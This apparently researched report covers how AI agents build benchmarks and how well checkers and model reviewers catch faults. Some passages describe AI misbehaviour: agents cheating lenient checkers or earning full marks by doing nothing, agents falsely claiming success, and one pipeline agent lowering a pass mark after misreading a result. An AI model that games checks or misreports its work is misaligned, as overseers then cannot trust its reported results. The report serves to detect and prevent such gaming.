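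Checkers can also contain values copied from the starting data, which can cause errors when a pipeline produces several versions of an item. Ning and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must reassign a garden plot and keep its initial status. The status was "Active" when one model wrote its checker, and the model wrote that word into the code. In a second version, where the status was initially "Dormant", the checker failed attempts that correctly left the status alone and passed one that wrongly changed it to "Active". Such errors were uncommon. Of the checkers that judged every original attempt correctly, 83 of 89 by DeepSeek Flash and 80 of 83 by DeepSeek Pro were still right after a relevant change to the data.

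### Control attempts and mutation testing

A control attempt is one whose correct verdict the developers know before the checker marks it. Different controls expose different faults.

| Control | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched environment | Fail | The checker passes an agent that does nothing |
| Reference solution | Pass | The checker may reject everything, or the solution may be wrong |
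| Near miss, with one step removed or one value changed | Fail | The checker doesn't test one of the requirements |
| Alternative valid solution | Pass | The checker tests for something the task doesn't require |
| The same attempt marked again | Same verdict | Chance or leftover data affects the verdict |
| One check deleted from the checker | At least one verdict changes | None of the control attempts depends on that check |

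The last control is a form of mutation testing, in which developers deliberately damage a program to see whether their tests detect the damage. Here they damage the checker to find gaps in the set of control attempts. Suppose the refund checker confirms that total.txt exists, that it contains a single number, and that the number is 1284.50. The developers have two controls, the untouched environment and the reference solution. If they delete the comparison with 1284.50, the untouched environment still fails because there is no file, and the reference solution still passes. Neither verdict changes, so these controls don't test the comparison. A near miss that includes a February refund fills the gap, because the full checker fails it and the damaged one passes it.

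In VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such alterations to the published checkers, and their attempts detected every one. This method can't reveal a check that the author never wrote, since there is nothing to delete. Near misses based on the instruction rather than the checker's code are better for finding missing checks.

Developers can also damage the solution and see whether the checker rejects it. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes doing this for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For 385 of them (77%), at least one altered program still passed every existing test. The share of faulty checkers may be lower, because an altered program can still be correct, and someone has to judge which ones are wrong.

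It also matters why an invalid attempt fails. The bank-card checker failed every invalid attempt, which would look like success in a test that used only invalid ones. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make programs run faster, has a stricter set of 14 controls. Four are unchanged programs and two are permitted changes, and the checker passed all six. The other eight each break a particular requirement, and each failed the check for that requirement. Four of the eight would have passed older checks that examined one component instead of the whole application. Fourteen controls can confirm that the named checks work but are too few to give an error rate for the benchmark.

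Controls need to be rerun after every repair to a checker. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a model tighten the checkers of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks to stop agents from cheating. Claude Opus 5 passed 93.8% of its honest attempts when each repaired checker also had to accept known valid solutions and a fresh attempt, but only 83.0% without those requirements.

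### What a checker can observe

A checker marks the evidence an attempt leaves behind, which may not cover everything in the instruction. If the refund checker has only the final folder, it can read total.txt but can't determine whether the agent asked the user before overwriting an older file. If it also has the conversation, it can look for the question, but it may be misled by an agent's false claim to have done something.

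*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents write poor checkers partly because they assume the checker will have access to the same information they do. The Veritas system, from ByteDance, adds three aids to OpenCode, an existing coding scaffold. Like the models in VerifierBench, the agent that writes the checker has no reference solution.

The first form of help is a list of the evidence that the checker will receive. For τ²-bench, the list includes the conversation and the database before and after the attempt. For Terminal-Bench, it includes only the files left at the end. Each check must rely on listed evidence, and the checker skips any requirement that this evidence can't settle. If the database can settle a point, it overrides the conversation. In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity. Plain OpenCode's checker accepted a conversation in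 which the customer gave a date of birth, even though the database recorded no identity check. Veritas's checker required the database record and correctly failed the attempt.

The second aid is a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, which the agent can search for requirements that the task doesn't state. Veritas uses it only when the checker can see what an agent did or said. In one task, an airline customer wanted to use her full free baggage allowance on a basic-economy ticket. Without the library, Claude Code saw that no basic-economy booking in the database included a bag, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a checker that failed the correct booking. With Veritas's three aids, Claude Code found a rule that linked the allowance to membership level and correctly inferred that this customer could take one bag.

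The third aid is a set of nine principles for writing checkers. They include judging results rather than methods, failing attempts that do nothing or only claim success, using the loosest comparison that still separates right answers from wrong ones, and always delivering a checker that loads.

Loose comparisons can let wrong answers pass, and the study's control attempts may not reveal this. In a Terminal-Bench task about proteins, the agent must identify particular positions in six sequences, and the official checker accepts only the exact answer. Two scaffolds other than Veritas guessed the answer and wrote checkers that failed the reference solution. With one of the models, Veritas wrote a checker that tested only whether the answer had the right format and whether each position held cysteine, an amino acid. That checker agreed with the official verdict on all seven controls, but it would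 also pass an attempt that listed every cysteine. The controls didn't reveal this because the six wrong ones had missing or damaged answer files.

### How well Veritas agrees with official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues compared the generated checkers with the official ones, meaning those released with each benchmark. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

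κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the generated checker passes a share *c* of the attempts and the official checker passes a share *r*, chance agreement is *cr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*). Suppose the official checker passes 40 of 100 attempts. A generated checker passes 30 of those 40 and fails the other 70 attempts, so the two agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and κ is (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.78. A checker that failed all 100 attempts would agree with the official one 60% of the time, but its κ would be 0. The study counts a missing verdict as wrong.

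The researchers used official verdicts as labels only after screening them. The official checker had to pass the reference solution, pass some attempts and fail others, and give the same verdicts in three runs. Deleting one of its checks had to change a verdict, and the researchers examined every verdict that contradicted the intended one. On the two terminal benchmarks, they skipped the repeated runs and the deletions. They also excluded half of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, mostly because the reference solution failed or produced no verdict on their systems.

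The main comparison used one model, GLM-5.2, in Veritas and in seven other scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas (κ) | Best of the seven | Worst of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 | 0.164 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 | 0.396 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 | −0.043 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 | −0.201 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but it led the best alternative by only 0.03 to 0.08. Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once, and when they repeated two of them on τ²-bench, κ changed by 0.083 and 0.040. They had also designed Veritas using the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, so the terminal benchmarks are the fairer test. With two other models, Veritas beat the model developer's own scaffold on all four benchmarks, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex beat Veritas on the three they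 could compare.

The gap between the best and worst scaffolds is better established. On Terminal-Bench, much of it arose because some scaffolds failed to deliver a checker or delivered one that didn't run. The pi scaffold had the highest agreement there (0.671) when it returned a verdict, but it returned none for 67 of 189 attempts, which reduced its κ to 0.048. Adding the three aids to Claude Code raised its κ from 0.238 to 0.586, largely because it delivered more working checkers.

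Without the information in the library, Veritas's κ on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.472, below plain OpenCode's 0.563. The library's airline rules came from other tasks in τ²-bench, and its banking rules were titles of the benchmark's own policy documents. The other scaffolds had neither, so the comparison partly measures the information the agents were given. A developer writing tests for a new field would need to supply similar rules.

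Extra information was harmful without the authoring principles. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the principles, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts, and κ fell to 0.250. Even the complete system was too strict. On Terminal-Bench, its checkers correctly failed the untouched environment in 97% of tasks but passed the reference solution in only 45%.

That agrees with VerifierBench, but the two studies are not independent, because Jianing Yin, Ziyi Chen and Daoan Zhang co-wrote both. The results from Ning and colleagues and from Zhong and colleagues are better corroboration because they come from other groups.

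### Faults in official checkers

Zhang and colleagues' screening controls also revealed faults in the official checkers, and the team extended the audit to three more benchmarks. The table counts only faults they confirmed by running an attempt.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 checkers pass a wrong attempt or fail a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 pass a near miss, and in 24 the database comparison passes an agent that does nothing |
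| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a fix with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 verdicts change when a model judge marks the same answer twice, and 47 correct paraphrases fail |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 pass a defective output |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 39 | 3 pass a defective output |

Most of these checkers were too lenient. In Agents' Last Exam, one checker for a data-processing task compared five totals but not the customer assigned to each transaction, so it gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". In 23 of the 24 τ²-bench tasks, only the database comparison counted towards the score, so an agent could earn full marks by doing nothing.

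Altered solutions that pass a checker need careful reading before they are counted as checker errors. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests passed 44 of the 133 attempts that the researchers had made by cutting or corrupting the reference solution. The researchers reviewed these 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement. Some of the cuts had removed only a line that printed a message.

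Official checkers may be more lenient than generated ones because developers normally run the reference solution before release. They notice a checker that rejects everything, but can miss one that accepts too much. If so, a pipeline that adds a reference run but doesn't test wrong answers that are almost right will remove many of its strict checkers and keep the lenient ones.

The audit's methods are also more likely to find checkers that are too lenient than ones that are too strict. Many of its control attempts are damaged copies of the reference solution, which test whether a checker accepts wrong answers. On τ²-bench, its valid alternatives only made harmless additions to the reference, such as an extra query, and no official checker rejected one. OpenAI's reviewers, who considered other ways of fixing each bug in SWE-bench, flagged most of the tasks for overly strict tests.

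## Reviewing finished items: model reviewers compared with people

Control attempts test the checker but can miss faults in the rest of the item. If the refund instruction doesn't say whether to count refunds that the shop later reversed, the item will be unfair even if the reference solution and the checker agree. Somebody has to read the parts together to notice the problem. When developers reviewed SWE-bench items this way in 2024, it took about ten reviews for each item kept. A model can read an item for a few cents, but it may miss many flaws.

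### Why accuracy says little about missed flaws

*BenchAgents* describes an early attempt, from 2024, to have a separate agent review finished items. Four agents, all running GPT-4o, made two tests of 2,000 items each. In the calendar test, a model has to find a meeting time that suits several people. In the writing test, it has to produce a long text, such as a lesson plan, that meets a list of constraints.

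The planning agent decides what will vary between items, such as the number of people in the meeting, and which constraints an answer must satisfy. The generation agent writes code that picks values for these and turns them into a prompt. The evaluation agent writes the checker. The verification agent acts as the validator and applies five quality checks:

- Clarity: the prompt is understandable and unambiguous.
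- Completeness: the prompt includes every constraint planned for the item.
- Consistency: the values in the prompt match the planned ones.
- Feasibility: at least one answer satisfies all the constraints.
- Complexity: a number records how tightly the constraints limit the answer.

The pipeline discards items that fail a check. An ordinary program checks whether the calendar items are feasible by searching for a free slot. GPT-4o makes the other pass-or-fail judgements by reading the prompt. To test those judgements, two people marked 50 unfiltered items from each test. An item counted as passing a check only if both people passed it.

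| Test and check | Items GPT-4o failed, out of all those generated | Accuracy on the 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar: clarity | 1% | 0.96 |
| Calendar: completeness | 4% | 0.90 |
| Calendar: consistency | 4% | 0.86 |
| Writing: clarity | 16% | 0.80 |
| Writing: completeness | 6% | 0.96 |
| Writing: consistency | 11% | 0.76 |
| Writing: feasibility | 27% | 0.76 |

*BenchAgents* concludes from these accuracies that the checks are reliable. But when most items are sound, a reviewer can have high accuracy without finding any flaws. If 10 items in 100 are flawed, a reviewer that passes everything is 90% accurate. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed.

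If the 50 items were typical of the rest, the table's two columns put limits on GPT-4o's recall. On the consistency of calendar items, GPT-4o disagreed with the people on 14% of items but failed only 4%. Even if it was wrong to fail all of those, it must have passed at least 10% of items that a person would have failed. Its recall would be highest if every item it failed was flawed. All 14 percentage points of disagreement would then be flawed items that it passed, so it would have caught 4 of every 18 flawed items, a recall of 22%. The same reasoning puts its recall in the writing test at no more than 31% for consistency and at least 60% for completeness.

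These limits are rough because the samples were small, and the human standard was strict because one person's objection could fail an item. Even so, a team that saw only the 0.86 accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that the reviewer might be missing most of the inconsistent items.

Developers also edited the agents' plans and code before using them. For the calendar test, their edits amounted to 41% of the length of the verification plan and 34% of the verification code. For the writing test, the figures were 15% and 5%. *BenchAgents* credits the heavier editing with producing better calendar items, although calendars are also easier to check with a program.

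### Comparing the parts of an item

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a model reviewer that looks for inconsistencies between an item's parts. It puts the instruction, reference solution, checker and environment settings into a single prompt. The model works out what the task requires, traces the reference solution and the checker line by line, looks for gaps in the instruction, and checks whether everything will run in the environment. Ordinary programs run some simple checks alongside it.

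Suppose the refund task's reference script leaves out refunds under £1, because the bookkeeper who wrote it always treats them as rounding corrections. The script works and the instruction is clearly written, so a reviewer who looked at either alone would probably approve it. The reviewer has to compare the two to see that the script applies a rule missing from the instruction.

BenchGuard sorts faults into four categories with 14 subcategories.

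| Where the fault is | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong method; wrong data; wrong output format |
| Checker | Penalises valid alternatives; checks something the instruction didn't ask for; can't handle every valid form of output; wrong numerical tolerance; expects a fixed result from a random process |
| Instruction | Leaves out something essential; contradicts itself or another part; asks for something impossible |
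| Environment | Missing or conflicting software; wrong file paths; too little time, computing power or network access |

Several rules in the prompt limit false alarms. The model must ignore details an agent could discover for itself, such as column names in a file, and report only choices that nothing in the environment reveals. If one repair would remove two faults, the model reports them as one. When a fault could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, the model assigns it to the instruction, because the solution usually just implements one reading of a vague request. Each finding includes evidence, a severity rating and the model's confidence that the fault is real. Tu and colleagues warn that these confidence figures are not calibrated probabilities.

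BenchGuard was first tested on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed in several rounds. The audit found 12 faults that the creators then confirmed. In one task, the instruction told the agent to analyse a file called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read a different file. Another task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the checker searched the list for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would have failed.

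The 12 faults show that the experts' review missed things, but they can't show how much BenchGuard misses. The list contains only faults that BenchGuard's own audits found, so any it overlooked are absent, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. They report that one model recovered 10 of the 12 and four others recovered 7 each. These figures compare the models with one another but don't measure the total number of faults.

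Measuring recall requires a list of issues that somebody else compiled. Such a list exists for 50 tasks in BIXBench, a bioinformatics test. Experts reviewed these tasks again and revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separate issues. Phylo, which employs some of the BenchGuard researchers, released the revised tasks, but the paper describes the revisions as independent of BenchGuard.

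Five models each reviewed all 50 tasks and together found 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%), counting an issue as found if any of the five found it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 (54.2%), and only 11 issues were found by three or more models. A language model decided whether each finding matched an issue, and the combined total fell to 19 or 17 when other models did the matching. The reviewers were leading models in early 2026, so current ones may do better.

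Pooling the models' findings also increased the number of false alarms. The models produced 383 findings, counting a problem once for each model that reported it. Of these, 111 at least partly matched an issue raised by an expert. Tu and colleagues judged that only 24 of the other 272 were strong evidence of a fault. The rest included complaints about scoring with no demonstrated effect, objections to defensible scientific choices, and requests to state things the agent could already see. A developer who automatically discarded every flagged task would therefore lose many sound ones.

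The 24 strong findings covered five distinct problems that the experts had not listed. In one task, all five models flagged that the reference solution removed two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, which the instruction didn't mention. In another, the question was about jackdaws, but the expected answer seemed to describe a chromosome of the zebra finch. Tu and colleagues treat these problems as probable faults because nobody has confirmed them. Experts also noticed things that the models missed, such as an ambiguous use of "frequency ratio".

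The five-model audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. Sorting the unmatched findings by hand took less than an hour because each one cited its supporting lines. At that price, even a reviewer with moderate recall is worth using, as long as nobody treats a lack of findings as proof that an item is sound.

Showing the reviewer an agent's attempt at a task can help, but not always. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5.4 recovered 7 of the 12 known faults without an attempt and 10 when it could also read a program that an agent had written for the task. On BIXBench, where the extra material was only a summary of an attempt, the number of issues recovered rose from 11 to 16 for Gemini 3.0 Flash but fell from 13 to 8 for Opus 4.6.

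### Agents and engineers on the same tasks

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro is a larger comparison in which model-assisted reviewers and people judged the same tasks. The tasks come from programmers' changes to real projects, so the audit provides evidence about reviewers but not about agents that write tasks.

An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and records of models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In the agent-assisted review, several agents investigated each task independently. They could run the tests, read the project's files and study how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task, forming an opinion from the problem, the tests and the reference solution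 before they looked at the filter's analysis. They referred disagreements for further review.

The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Where the agent-assisted review identified faults, the engineers' categories overlapped with its categories in 74% of cases. The engineers were more likely to find several faults in the same task. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review.

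The agents may have missed about 50 broken tasks, or the engineers may have been too severe, as OpenAI suspected of its 2024 screening. The audit had no third source that could show which group was right. However, "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, including the 37 that they didn't finally count as broken.

Both totals leave out any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter didn't flag, because nobody reviewed them. If 10% of those 445 were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34.1% to about 40%. The filter is probably more likely to miss tests that check too little than tests that are too strict, because overly strict tests cause suspicious failures, while a pass on a lax test looks like any other pass.

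Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged tasks would have reduced this uncertainty. If engineers had checked 59 and found nothing wrong, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the unflagged tasks, or roughly 22, were broken. Any pipeline with a model reviewer can do the same by having people check some of the items the reviewer passed as well as the ones it flagged.

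### What people found in generated items

Audits of human-made tests don't show how many flawed items a generating pipeline lets through. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare count of generated items that people rejected. Its test, SkillGenBench, measures how well a model can read a code repository or a long document and write a "skill", a reusable package of instructions and scripts for a certain kind of work. Another agent then tries to use the skill to do a task.

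A model generates the tasks and their test cases, which then go through automatic checks. A strong model first attempts each task from memory, then with the source material but no skill. If it succeeds at least 20% of the time from memory, or at least 50% with the source, the pipeline sends the task back for revision. For each remaining task, the pipeline writes a reference skill and improves it using feedback from the test cases. If an agent still can't pass the task with this skill, the task also goes back for revision.

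People then inspected 678 candidates and kept 187, or 27.6%. Zhou and colleagues describe this inspection as the step after the automatic checks, which implies that all 678 had passed them, although the paper doesn't say so outright. To be kept, a task had to meet five criteria:

- It is moderately difficult and needs the source material.
- It states its inputs, outputs and constraints clearly.
- A program or a well-defined measurement can mark it.
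- Its test cases cover ordinary, unusual and adversarial inputs.
- Its tests are consistent with the reference answers and don't give anything away.

The 27.6% doesn't measure how many items were sound. Reviewers could reject a fair and solvable task for being too easy or having too few test cases, and they sent repairable tasks back for revision. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many tasks failed each criterion or whether a revised task counted as a new candidate. The figure does show that automatic checks for difficulty and solvability were a poor substitute for the judgement of the people who ran the project, who disagreed with the checks about nearly three candidates in four.

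The checks suggest some explanations. Removing tasks that a strong model can already do leaves a higher proportion of flawed ones, as any selection for difficulty does. The final check should counteract this, because an agent has to pass the task. But the pipeline uses the test cases to improve the reference skill, so the skill can end up including requirements that appear only in the tests. An agent that passes with such a skill hasn't shown that the task description and source material are enough to complete the task.

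The instructions to the generating model make reviewing even harder. For tasks based on documents, the model must leave the document's specific thresholds and formulas out of the question, so that nobody can answer it without reading the document. A reviewer therefore has to know the document to tell whether it supplies the information missing from the question.

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for BenchHarness, a system first called Benchmark Agent. The system made 16 tests of 200 questions each, involving text, images and sound. A user describes in a sentence what to test, such as whether a model can follow one speaker when several talk at once. One group of agents divides this into subtasks and finds existing datasets that could support them. Another agent designs, builds and reviews each question. The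 question gets one repair if it needs one, then a final inspection. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did all of this work.

For each test, two people independently judged 50 questions, and a question failed if either person failed it. On average, 99.1% of questions passed the check that the evidence matched the question, and 99.6% passed the check that the question tested the intended ability. People also checked the reference answers to all 3,200 questions and found 98.2% correct, ranging from 96% to 100% across the 16 tests.

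Several differences help explain why these figures are so much higher than SkillGenBench's. Zhou and colleagues counted what people rejected while the test was still being built, whereas Xiong and colleagues evaluated finished questions that had passed the system's own review. That review rejected 23% of candidates on average in trials on three of the tests. Xiong and colleagues' questions also need no working software environment, and they start from datasets that people have already labelled. The remaining errors were more common when a question went well beyond the label. For example, one question in the animal reasoning test, where only 96% of answers were correct, starts from a photograph labelled "German Shepherd" and asks how to reassign the dog's herding duties.

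The check on the answers has a weakness because the reviewers had help from GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that wrote the questions. If it had misread a source while writing a question, it might repeat the mistake while helping a reviewer, who would then be less likely to object. The published results contain a hint that the model shares errors with its own answer keys. On the geographic reasoning test, reviewers judged 96.5% of the reference answers correct, yet GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.5%. Unless Xiong and colleagues corrected the answers before they tested the model, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, which must have agreed with at least four answers that the reviewers considered wrong.

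Even this error rate is enough to make strong models hard to compare. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 97.0% on the animal reasoning test and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 95.0%. The difference is four questions, fewer than the eight wrong answers reviewers had found in that test.

### How much human involvement is worthwhile

The strongest practical argument for leaving people out is speed. Kim and colleagues, whose AutoSciBench generates tests of scientific data analysis, point out that expert annotation is expensive and makes it hard to keep tests up to date as agents improve. Xiong and colleagues similarly see test-making as a process that developers can rerun whenever the models or questions change.

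The low scores on AutoSciBench's tests are weak evidence of the tests' quality because broken tasks also lower scores, as Li and colleagues point out in *Aligning Autoresearch*. The tests' high quality ratings are stronger evidence, but a rater may not notice that a clear and plausible question has a wrong answer.

Shahidi and colleagues provide better evidence with the coding tests they built at Meta. They checked whether the finished tests correctly ranked systems that had played no part in building them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. Both differences were in the expected direction and too large to put down to chance. GPT-5.5 also did the marking, which might have helped it in the first comparison, but the second involved only a Claude model.

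The tests did this even though engineers had rated six of the 30 tasks they sampled as poor. With a sample that small, the true share of poor tasks could be from about 8% to 39%. A team that only wants to know which of two coding tools is better for its own work may reasonably decide that such a test is good enough, because tasks that every system fails make the comparison less precise but don't favour either tool. If the team wants to know how much of the work a tool can do, the same poor tasks will make the estimate too low.

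OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from its audit. It argues that having experienced developers write new benchmark tasks would keep the tasks realistic and demanding and allow better oversight throughout. It attributes the faults in SWE-Bench Pro to the use of material written for other purposes. The original programmers wrote bug reports for colleagues who could ask questions, and they wrote tests to confirm one particular fix.

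That is a good argument against converting old projects into tests automatically, but it doesn't show that experts write better items than agents do, because the audit didn't compare the two. Items written by experts also need review, as the wrong file name in ScienceAgentBench showed. Tu and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, think that authors leave out what seems obvious to them. A model reviewer that has never seen the task doesn't have that problem, which may be why all five models noticed the missing samples.

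Both sides leave a role for people but disagree mainly about when that role begins. Li and colleagues separate deciding what to measure from deciding how to measure it. In their system, a person can supply nothing, one sentence of intent, or a detailed specification with a selected list of sources. OpenAI would have people make both decisions. SkillGenBench has agents write the tasks and people inspect every candidate at the end. People inspected 3.6 candidates for each item kept. If one person looked at each candidate, that is less reviewing than SWE-bench needed, but still far more than most automated pipelines allow for.

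Shahidi and colleagues now require a person to approve every acceptance or rejection of a finished test, after an early mistake by their agent. While the agent was building its first test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its name in the settings was invalid, so it had never run. The agent took the score as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60 out of 100. Three of the models then had almost identical pass rates, but the agent's rules allowed the test through, and the team later had to withdraw its acceptance. Reading the tasks one at a time would not have revealed the mistake, which was in how the agent interpreted a result. The team now also requires a check that every model has actually run before anyone interprets its score.

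Repairs also need a person's approval, because the choice of repair depends on what the developers want to learn. BenchGuard suggests a repair for each fault, but Tu and colleagues advise against applying these automatically. For the task with the missing samples, developers could tell the agent to remove KL3 and WL3, or they could keep the samples and recalculate the answer. Either repair would make the instruction and the reference solution agree. But if the samples are unreliable, the first tests whether an agent can follow an instruction to drop them, while the second rewards an agent for analysing data that an expert would have thrown out. A third option is to supply the evidence that the samples are bad, without pointing it out, and see whether the agent notices. A reviewer that compares the parts of an item can't determine which of these options suits the developers' purpose.

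## Whether separate agents make separate mistakes

A second agent's approval of an item adds evidence only if that agent would have caught some of the flaws the first one missed. If both agents assume that "refunds" includes refunds the shop later reversed, both will pass an instruction that doesn't specify whether to count them. The number of agents in a pipeline is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly it checks an item.

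### Four kinds of separation

Developers can give two agents different prompts, information, underlying models or methods. The table shows each kind of separation applied to the refund item.

| What differs | Example | A fault this can expose | What the agents may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One model writes the item, then looks for faults under a new prompt | A slip, such as a mistyped file name | Any assumption the model makes whatever its prompt |
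| Information | The solver sees the instruction but not the reference solution | A file name that appears only in the reference solution | A misreading that comes naturally to both |
| Model | A Claude model reviews an item that a GPT model wrote | A habit peculiar to one developer's models | Habits common to most models |
| Method | One agent reads the checker and another runs it on "£1,284.50" | A checker that looks right but rejects a correct answer | A correct form of answer that neither agent thinks of |

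The easiest way to create separate agents is to give the same model different prompts. *C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Tencent of how agents use software tools to handle a series of related requests. Five roles generated the data: a user, a planner that chose the tools, an assistant that talked to the user, a simulated tool that returned results, and a reviewer that checked the format and order of the planner's steps. A single language model could play all five, but the user's questions came from a randomly chosen model in Tencent's HunYuan series, and HunYuan-TurboS generated the rest. The reviewer therefore had the same training as the planner.

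About 62% of the generated data was accurate before people corrected it. Yu and colleagues label this figure "raw generation without checks", so it may describe drafts that the reviewer role hadn't yet filtered. The human corrections are better evidence on whether separate checkers help. Accuracy was 86% after annotators had checked their own work twice, and 94% after they had checked each other's. A senior expert then brought the reported accuracy to 100%, but examined only the disputed cases and a tenth of the rest.

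### What correlated misses do to a second review

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of flawed items. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is larger:

both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here *p* is the share of flawed items that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same items. If *p* is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12% of flawed items. Out of 100 flawed items, the first reviewer passes 20, and the second catches 8 of those instead of the 16 it would catch if the misses were independent.

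Such a correlation can arise even between reviewers with nothing in common, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose that a third of all flaws are subtle, and that each reviewer misses 60% of the subtle ones and none of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all flaws. If chance alone decides which subtle flaws each one misses, both will miss 36% of the subtle flaws, which is 12% of all flaws, the same result as before.

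Adding another developer's model won't help if the same flaws are hard for it to detect. Checking items with a different method might help, because an agent that runs an item can easily detect some flaws that are hard to notice in the text, such as a missing program. Different methods can even catch more flaws than reviewers whose mistakes are independent. If two methods each missed 20% of flaws but never the same ones, together they would catch every flaw, and the correlation between their misses would be −0.25.

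Less correlated mistakes also lead to more sound items being lost if the pipeline discards an item whenever either reviewer objects. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound items, the pair will discard 19% of them when their mistakes are independent and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Some pipelines check a reference answer by having another model solve the question. A wrong answer passes this check if the second model makes the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard's multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures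 were 42% and 13%.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the ρ in the formula. But they show that agreement between a proposer and a solver is weaker evidence for an answer than it appears. Pairs from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

Shared errors also affect marking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured how similar two models' answers were after subtracting the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the analysis controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B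 accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, but newer studies have had similar results.

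Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts such a figure into an equivalent number of independent judges:

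effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this gives 2.2. However many similar judges a developer added, the result would never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. But grouping the items by how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

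The correlation was higher still among recent leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, with a margin of error from 0.42 to 0.68. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges by the formula above.

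Choosing another developer made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Changing the prompt style didn't help either. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by prompting each of five small models in two styles. On the same benchmark, judges with different styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style.

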